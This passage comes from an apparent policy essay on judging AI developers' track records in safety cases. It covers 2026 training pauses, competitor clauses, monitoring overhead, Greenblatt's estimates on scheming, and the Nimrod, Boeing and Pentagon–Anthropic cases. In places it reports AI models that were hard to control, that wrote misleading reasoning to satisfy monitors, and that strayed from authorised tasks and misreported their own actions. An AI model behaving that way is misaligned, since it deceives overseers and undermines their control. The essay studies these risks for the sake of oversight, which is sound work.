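| How long did Northmoor take to publish each incident? | Incident log and publication dates | 4. Northmoor reports incidents | Incidents that nobody noticed |

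Two auditors with the same logs should get nearly the same answers, which solves most of the reliability problem. Validity is also easier to establish. If a developer claims in its safety case that staff review flagged conversations within a day, the share reviewed within a day measures that claim directly, and nobody has to show that companies with a high share cause fewer catastrophes.

Research on workplace safety gives this approach some support. In a 2006 study that Morrow and colleagues describe, Neal and Griffin followed groups of workers for five years. How safely workers behaved predicted accident rates the following year, but their ratings of their group's attitude to safety did not.

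The NRC has also built its oversight of safety culture on narrow facts. After serious damage to the reactor vessel head was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, the agency changed its inspections to detect weaknesses in culture, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. Inspectors could label a finding with an underlying cause, such as poor control of maintenance work. Under the rules that Morrow and colleagues describe, four findings with the same label within a year counted as a pattern. NRC staff then judged whether the plant was dealing with that specific weakness, rather than judging the plant's character.

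Some of the most useful material in the AI Safety Index is what developers disclosed about their own practices. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". For a safety case about a model's use inside the company, this matters more than OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, because it shows that staff were using the model before outsiders had finished testing it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so assessors who count such a fact against a developer should be at least as hard on those that did not answer.

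As with tests, assessors would have to choose the questions before seeing the answers. They would also have to decide in advance what to do about a bad answer, such as whether three late incident reports should delay Tern's release or only lead to closer monitoring.

Narrow facts can support high confidence only about things that happen often. To be 95% sure that Northmoor publishes at least 99.5% of the incidents it finds on time, an auditor would need to see about 600 on-time reports in a row:

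ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 598

Northmoor might review 600 flagged conversations in a day, but it would probably never have 600 serious incidents or 600 vetoes. A long run of punctual reports could also cover only minor problems that the company could admit without harming itself.

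## What AI developers' incentives and conduct show so far

No AI developer has a record long enough to support that kind of confidence. An assessor would have about three years of promises, revised promises, safety reports, pauses and disputes to examine, most of them at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each event is evidence about the developer's candour, competence or consistency over time, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the developer stood to gain or lose at the time.

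### How money and rivals affect a release decision

A developer pays most of the cost of delaying a model but would bear only part of the harm from releasing it too early. Suppose that Northmoor has built a more dangerous successor to Tern. An eight-week delay would cost the company $50 million a week in sales and would lower the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. The disaster would do $500 billion of damage, but Northmoor is worth only $100 billion and cannot lose more than that. With these invented numbers:

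Cost of the delay to Northmoor: 8 × $50 million = $400 million
Expected damage avoided: 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million
Expected loss that Northmoor avoids: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The delay prevents more damage than it costs, but it would lose Northmoor's owners money. This conflict can arise even if everyone at the company judges the risk correctly.

Investors can add to the pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing trillion-dollar public offerings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Shareholders who paid for fast growth will not welcome a long delay. But a listed company can also face lawsuits for hiding a known danger from its shareholders, so going public may make a developer more candid while making it harder to sustain a delay.

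Safeguards also use computing power that developers could otherwise use to serve customers. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If a developer monitored everything at that rate with a fixed number of chips, its models could do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, as much work as they could without monitoring. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

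A developer that delays may also lose customers to a rival with a better model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. Each company would lose less in a joint pause than by pausing alone, but Siddiqui thought the companies might find it hard to agree.

Some incentives favour caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused training in August. Several of its safety leaders had already left. Nolan thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then competing to look more attentive to safety, as long as this did not slow them so much that they lost customers.

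### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks account for this competition. The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, admit the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

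The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm if criminals can get the same help from another. This is sound for some kinds of misuse but weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds danger whatever the first one does.

The clause lets the least careful frontier developer set the minimum for everyone else. OpenAI has to stay above that minimum, but the framework doesn't fix how far above. OpenAI would also be judging a competitor's partly secret safeguards while it had a commercial reason to find them inadequate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a company that relaxed its safeguards under such a clause could argue that it was still following its own.

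Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contained the broader caveat that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's safety framework has had an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Competition can raise standards under this policy as well as lower them. According to GovAI, Anthropic promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and cost about the same. But Anthropic also argues that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if other companies matched them.

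If Northmoor's framework included a competitor clause, its third sub-claim would be false as written, because its safeguards would be guaranteed only while rivals kept comparable ones.

### Greenblatt's argument about short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, has argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He puts the chance at less than 20%. Such a case would have to show that a company's AI creates very little existential risk, perhaps less than 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

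One obstacle is that the company would have to protect its models from the highest-priority operations of the states that are best at hacking. Greenblatt expects no company to manage this within four years without a crippling loss of productivity.

The other is scheming. Suppose that all the evidence about a model looked favourable, which Greenblatt considers only about 15% likely. He might then still see a 3% chance that the model was scheming. To reach 0.25%, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13:

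(3 ÷ 97) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.0024

Monitoring and restrictions might provide part of that. But Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that they couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without burdening the company more than it could bear.

The rest of the argument is about incentives. A company that could not make the case would have to pause for many years, and would lose its place at the frontier unless its rivals paused too. Its leaders might also sincerely think that pausing was wrong, because a careful company with powerful AI could reduce the danger from careless ones. Greenblatt often agrees with them. He expects companies would probably continue even if they believed they were creating a 5% existential risk each year, though some might stop if they thought the risk was above 50%.

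These probabilities are one researcher's estimates, and part of the argument is out of date. When Greenblatt wrote, few companies had officially accepted that slowing down might ever be right. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

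The technical half of Greenblatt's argument has held up better. When OpenAI published its training guidelines in September, it acknowledged how hard it would be to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, while his argument concerns pauses of years.

If he is right, readers of a safety case should ask what the developer would do if the case failed. A company that intends to go ahead anyway has a strong reason to make a weak case look successful.

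### Promises and pauses

Anthropic's record of keeping its commitments includes a promise it withdrew and a pause it made when it no longer had a written duty to do so. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

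Anthropic also turned some planned safeguards, including a demanding level of security against theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. But GovAI points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The company also began publishing risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

People outside the company disagree about whether this was a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers think it was, and that some have concluded such commitments are worthless. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's staff had said they would revise the policy as they learned more, but had never said it depended on other companies adopting the same rules.

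Anthropic openly explained the change, which counts in favour of its candour. But it gave up a difficult promise in response to the kind of pressure that made the promise valuable, so there is less reason to trust it to keep difficult commitments. The policy had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July, so a safety case that relied on February's wording would have needed checking within months.

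In August, OpenAI technically kept its safety commitment, but the wording allowed it to continue some work on a model that might have Critical cyberattack capability. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model with that capability until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that capability in Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

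On a strict reading, the framework required OpenAI to stop all of that work. OpenAI could answer that it had not confirmed the capability, and that the framework requires it to specify safeguards, not to finish installing them. Both readings are defensible, so an assessor would learn little by asking only whether OpenAI had followed its framework. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

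The training pauses give clearer evidence. The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the pause | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra's cyberattack skills | Two incidents reported in late July, one during a test by AISI |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks |
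| Related costs | Monitoring overhead of about 20%; delays while staff rebuilt research systems | About 150 product engineers moved to security work from April |
| When the public learned of it | 18 August, while the largest run was still on hold | Around the start of September |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. But Steven Adler, a former employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

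Both companies acted after alarming incidents, so the pauses don't show that either would stop because of a worrying forecast alone. Anthropic's transfer of engineers is better evidence on that point, because it began three months before the incidents.

OpenAI went further in September, when it dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell slightly short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

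This decision is favourable evidence on all three qualities. OpenAI's tests were good enough to produce an unwelcome result, its managers acted on that result, and the company told the public. The decision is also stronger evidence of staying power than the August pause, because no public disaster involving this model had forced it. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improved version and kept its place at the frontier.

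Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection still holds after one responsible decision, because the same managers could have released the model, and outsiders might never have learned about the test results.

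### What developers disclose

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined them later. SaferAI found twelve frameworks to rate in 2025, so eight of the twenty companies had apparently still not kept the promise after the deadline. xAI published a draft in February and promised a revised version within three months, but took six.

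Some safety reports have also been late. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental, but customers could already use the model and needed the information just as much.

A late safety report is weak evidence of dishonesty, since staff may have been busy. It is better evidence about priorities, because the company finished the product on time and the safety report afterwards. Publishing on time doesn't make a report complete. Reed and colleagues studied three of the most detailed reports from that spring and found important omissions in all of them.

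Developers have since shared more information with outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). A company that expected METR to find something shameful would have been less likely to agree, so this is fairly strong evidence of candour. It would be stronger if METR had always indicated where it left supporting context out of the report.

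OpenAI also disclosed the concern about Astra quickly, publishing its statement the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability and before it had finished testing. The announcement may have drawn attention to how capable the model was, but it warned regulators and security specialists of a danger they could not have discovered themselves.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking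 out", but did not give details.

The researchers dispute this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

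The public facts about the dismissals don't show whether OpenAI was simply enforcing its rules on confidential material, as a company that cared about safety still would, or using them as a pretext to discourage contact with evaluators. An independent investigator who saw the messages and the policy could probably determine which happened. Without such an investigation, an assessor should not use the dismissals as evidence of OpenAI's motives.

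The firings may have a bad effect on other employees whichever account is true. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about them has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If staff are unsure what they may tell METR, some will say less than the rules allow, and evaluators will miss things. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff could measure this without deciding who was right.

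More staff concerns became public on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been hard or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

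OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

These interviews are limited evidence about staying power. Two dozen sources cannot show what share of the workforce agrees, and they described what they fear executives will do rather than what executives have done. The interviews also don't show that the companies were hiding their worries, since Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". They are more useful as evidence about the models, because the sources described specific model behaviour, such as writing misleading reasoning to satisfy human monitors.

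### How developers respond to problems

In its account of its August pause, OpenAI admitted to gaps in its monitoring, which bear on its competence. Before the Hugging Face attack, it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. After the attack, it extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at or above a certain capability, and then to every use of Astra with tools.

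Under the new arrangements, serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an immediate halt, which is firmer than OpenAI's own wording. An assessor who relied on news reports would have credited OpenAI with an automatic safeguard, when the company had at that point described a duty that its staff might not carry out.

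One company's response to one incident is a small sample. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for a general pattern in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Harvard research centre on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier AI by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and narrowed them down as follows:

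- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.
- Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response by the company.

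A company's response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to have documented the measure publicly and credited the outside finding. Only 25 findings received such a response. Governments did little better. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and took binding action on one.

The study leaves open how many of the other 86% of warnings companies ignored, because a developer might fix a weakness quietly so that attackers don't learn about it, or fix it without mentioning the evaluator. The share of warnings that led to a real fix could therefore be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%, and the true figure matters a great deal for judging competence.

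A developer's response to evaluators' findings is of no use as evidence if nobody outside the company can identify it. If Northmoor wanted credit for listening to evaluators, its safety case could include a log of every outside finding, what it did about each one and who confirmed the fix. Reviewers could then see both the fixes and the findings Northmoor had decided not to act on.

### How much to infer from the record

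Most of the events described here happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because those two companies disclose more than most. Suppose that a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year, notices 80% of them and publishes 90% of those it notices. A careless developer has 40, notices 30% and publishes 20%. The public would then learn of this many:

Careful developer: 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 7
Careless developer: 40 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 2

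Ranking developers by their number of published incidents would get the order backwards. An assessor should therefore not give xAI or DeepSeek credit for having fewer known failures than OpenAI. The assessor should treat a missing record as missing evidence and ask the developer to produce it.

Some more invented numbers show how much stronger a costly act of restraint is, as evidence, than a promise. Call a developer steady if it would keep its safeguards when they became expensive. Suppose that 95% of steady developers and 85% of unsteady ones would publish a promise to pause, while 60% of steady developers and 20% of unsteady ones would actually stop a large training run for several weeks. An assessor who began with even odds would then reach these conclusions:

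| What the developer did | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is steady |
|---|---|---|
| Published a promise to pause | 1.1 | 53% |
| Stopped a large run for several weeks | 3 | 75% |

Promises are still useful because they let outsiders notice when a company changes its mind. The public could see Anthropic's retreat in February only because the company had written down its earlier position.

The pauses of 2026 may deserve a ratio below 3, because OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paused at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. An unsteady developer would find it easier to stop when its main rival had stopped too. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to acting alone.

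Even at a ratio of 3, an assessor who started at 50% confidence would need five independent acts of restraint to reach the 99.5% that Tern's approval required. That level corresponds to odds of 199 to one, and five acts would multiply the starting odds by 3⁵, or 243. Decisions by the same managers in the same year are not independent, so the assessor would need more than five.

An assessor also cannot assume that a developer that behaves well when restraint delays it by weeks will do so when restraint delays it by years. Greenblatt's argument is about a long delay while rivals go ahead, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet faced anything comparable. Their circumstances are also changing. Anthropic paused its training before it had public shareholders, and its managers would now have to explain a similar pause to investors who can sell their shares the same day.

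## Whether judging developers would weaken safety cases

Even an accurate judgment of a developer's record could do harm if it changed how people handle the rest of the evidence. Opponents of formal inputs predict that once a safety case contains a favourable finding about Northmoor, reviewers will examine Tern less carefully, and Northmoor will work on improving the finding instead of the model. They also doubt that whoever makes the finding would be impartial. The best evidence for these worries comes from a British military aircraft, an American airliner, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

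### The Nimrod's thirty years of flying

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched something very hot in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and was out of the crew's reach, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

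BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading them. The ministry was relying on BAE's expertise and QinetiQ's independence, while QinetiQ was relying on BAE.

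They missed a danger that designers had created in stages, partly by adding a cooling system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together, the changes allowed fuel to reach very hot air pipes. One such pipe burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared. The inquiry thought the burst should have been a "wake up call", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

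Opponents of formal inputs can fairly say that thirty years of flying is a track record, and that it led people to stop looking for problems. But nobody had assessed the three organisations. They trusted each other informally, so no reviewer had to ask whether QinetiQ had read the reports. Haddon-Cave later told the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference that he had found a fundamental failure of leadership, culture and priorities, at a time when the ministry was reorganising and losing funds. An honest assessment of the ministry's team might have found the same thing before the accident. A written requirement alone would not have been enough, because the team already had a safety management plan and did not follow it.

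Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argues that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among her criticisms and notes that they echo Haddon-Cave's.

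Her opponents Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common objections to safety cases but concede that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015) went further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

A finding about the developer could worsen the bias if reviewers counted it twice. In the earlier example, a long training pause had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised a reviewer's confidence in the developer from 50% to 75%. If the pause also leads the reviewer to read an ambiguous monitoring log more generously, by another factor of 3, confidence rises to 90% without new evidence.

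Reviewers could reduce the problem by grading the evidence about Tern before they read the file on Northmoor. They would still know that Tern was Northmoor's model, but recording the two judgments separately would let someone else check whether one had affected the other.

### Boeing's authority to approve its own designs

In a 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked Leveson's supporters why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, civil aviation's designated engineering representatives didn't suffer from it too. The regulator authorises these engineers to approve designs on its behalf, often while a manufacturer employs them. Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, added that some companies put the same equipment through both aviation certification and safety-case reviews,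 and that its writer had seen no systematic bias in the reviewers.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, made delegated approval a much less reassuring example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of a new airliner itself, so Congress has it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. Boeing had held this authority since 2009. Some of its employees, called authorised representatives, could confirm for the FAA that designs met the agency's rules, as AirInsight explains, but Boeing still paid them.

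The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's majority staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (summarised in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

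Some of the findings concern information that never reached the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Business Jet Traveler points out that the rules did not require Boeing to share it. In 2016 an authorised representative also raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to resolve them.

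FAA managers contributed to the failure by overruling their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes the FAA's reply that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". The FAA had some grounds for this claim, because American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the crashes.

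In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of the safety culture of companies with this authority. The FAA's expert panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducting more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit where its authorised representatives worked, leaving managers fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate. But some opportunities remained, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs, so a representative could still be penalised for reporting an unwelcome fact to the FAA.

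Delegation also makes it harder to notice when a company stops deserving it. Suppose that a regulator checks 40 documents a year from an ordinary developer but only 10 from one it trusts. The trusted developer then deteriorates, and 5% of its documents become misleading. The chance that the regulator finds at least one of them within a year is:

With 40 checks: 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%
With 10 checks: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

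The regulator's trust has more than halved its chance of discovering that the trust is a mistake.

Supporters of formal inputs can reply that assessing a developer need not have these effects. A finding about Northmoor could give reviewers something extra to check while leaving the tests of Tern as demanding as before. But an overworked regulator that has just spent months establishing that Northmoor is reliable would be strongly tempted to save time on those tests. The FDA's precertification pilot, for example, offered shorter product reviews as its main reward.

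### Governance made for the assessor

A company can also give an assessor what the assessor wants to see. Leveson's testimony to the US Senate, *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, described a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, listed the faults of the military documents he had examined, including "audits of process only" and decorative "shelf-ware". He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming that the system was safe.

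The expert panel found that by 2024 Boeing's safety management procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks, so an assessor who read only the procedures would have given the company a good mark. But the procedures and training were so complex, and changed so often, that they confused employees, some of whom did not understand their own role in the system.

Rewarding good paperwork would make it less informative. Suppose that 90% of sound AI developers and 30% of unsound ones have an impressive governance file, which documents a safety committee, a whistleblowing policy and a favourable staff survey. Suppose also that the share of unsound developers with such a file rises to 80% after regulators announce that having one will speed up approval.

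| | Likelihood ratio of a good file | Likelihood ratio of a poor file |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 3 | 0.14 |
| After the reward | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Once developers are rewarded for having a good file, a good file is almost no evidence that a developer is sound. A poor file is weaker evidence than it was before the reward, but it still halves the odds that the developer is sound, because a company that cannot produce a good file even when rewarded for it probably has something wrong with it.

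Assessors could rely instead on records that a company keeps for its own purposes, such as the logs of Northmoor's review queue, but companies can distort these too. If Northmoor had to show that staff read 97% of flagged conversations within a day, they could meet the target by closing conversations after a glance. An assessor would have to reread a sample to detect this.

Governance that a company sets up for show can still be useful. If Northmoor creates a safety committee with a veto only to please its assessor, a worried engineer will still have somewhere to take a concern, and managers who ignore the committee will leave evidence that they did. So it makes sense to ask for such committees, but having one shouldn't make a company seem much more trustworthy.

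### The Pentagon's judgment of Anthropic

The clearest recent example of a government formally judging an AI developer arose from a contract dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 26 February Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply-chain risk, and the department began to remove Claude from its systems.

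Under Secretary Emil Michael justified this decision in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails or its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law and had dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

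The department used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Among other things, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
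| Ruling | A federal judge in California set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September |
| Position in late November | Blocked | In force, with a petition for rehearing undecided |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach models already running on military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the department did not trust it.

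The California judge, Rita Lin, also found fault with how the department reached its decision. The law required it to consider less intrusive measures, and the record contained no evidence that it had. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael said a reorganisation had moved the responsibility to his office. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

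The appeals court thought the department's worry was reasonable. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

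Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government's position after it lost in California. He accepted that judges should review national security decisions, but thought the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military depends on. Anthropic replies in its petition to the full appeals court that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

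The dispute shows how one act can support opposite judgments of a developer. Anthropic kept two restrictions on its model even though it risked losing an agreement worth up to $200 million. Someone who worries that developers will drop their safeguards under pressure could take this as evidence that Anthropic would keep them, while a customer who wants the restrictions removed could take it as evidence that Anthropic is an unreliable supplier. A regulator that also bought AI models for the military would have a reason to prefer the customer's view, and might do so without noticing.

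This was a procurement decision, so it is an imperfect guide to how a safety regulator would behave. Customers routinely judge their suppliers, and Lin agreed that the department could choose another vendor. The formal process also helped Anthropic, because section 3252 set conditions and required written reasons, which a court could compare with the evidence and reject. If officials delay a release without specifying their grounds, the developer has much less to challenge.

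### Newcomers without a record

Judging developers by their conduct also favours established companies, which have a longer record to assess. A newcomer that has never had an incident can't show how it handled one. Assessment could also take up a larger share of a newcomer's budget. If assessing a developer's organisation costs $10 million a year, that is 1% of a $1 billion annual research budget but 20% of a $50 million one. If established companies help to write the criteria, as they might in a standards body modelled on FINRA, they could choose ones they already meet.

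This disadvantage would be partly justified. A newcomer that built a model as dangerous as Tern would need working safeguards as much as Northmoor does, and nobody would have seen it maintain any. Reviewers could let it make up for its short history in other ways, such as having outside evaluators on site from the beginning or releasing its model to a few hundred verified customers first. They also shouldn't assume that a developer with a long record has a good one.

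### Checks on the people who judge

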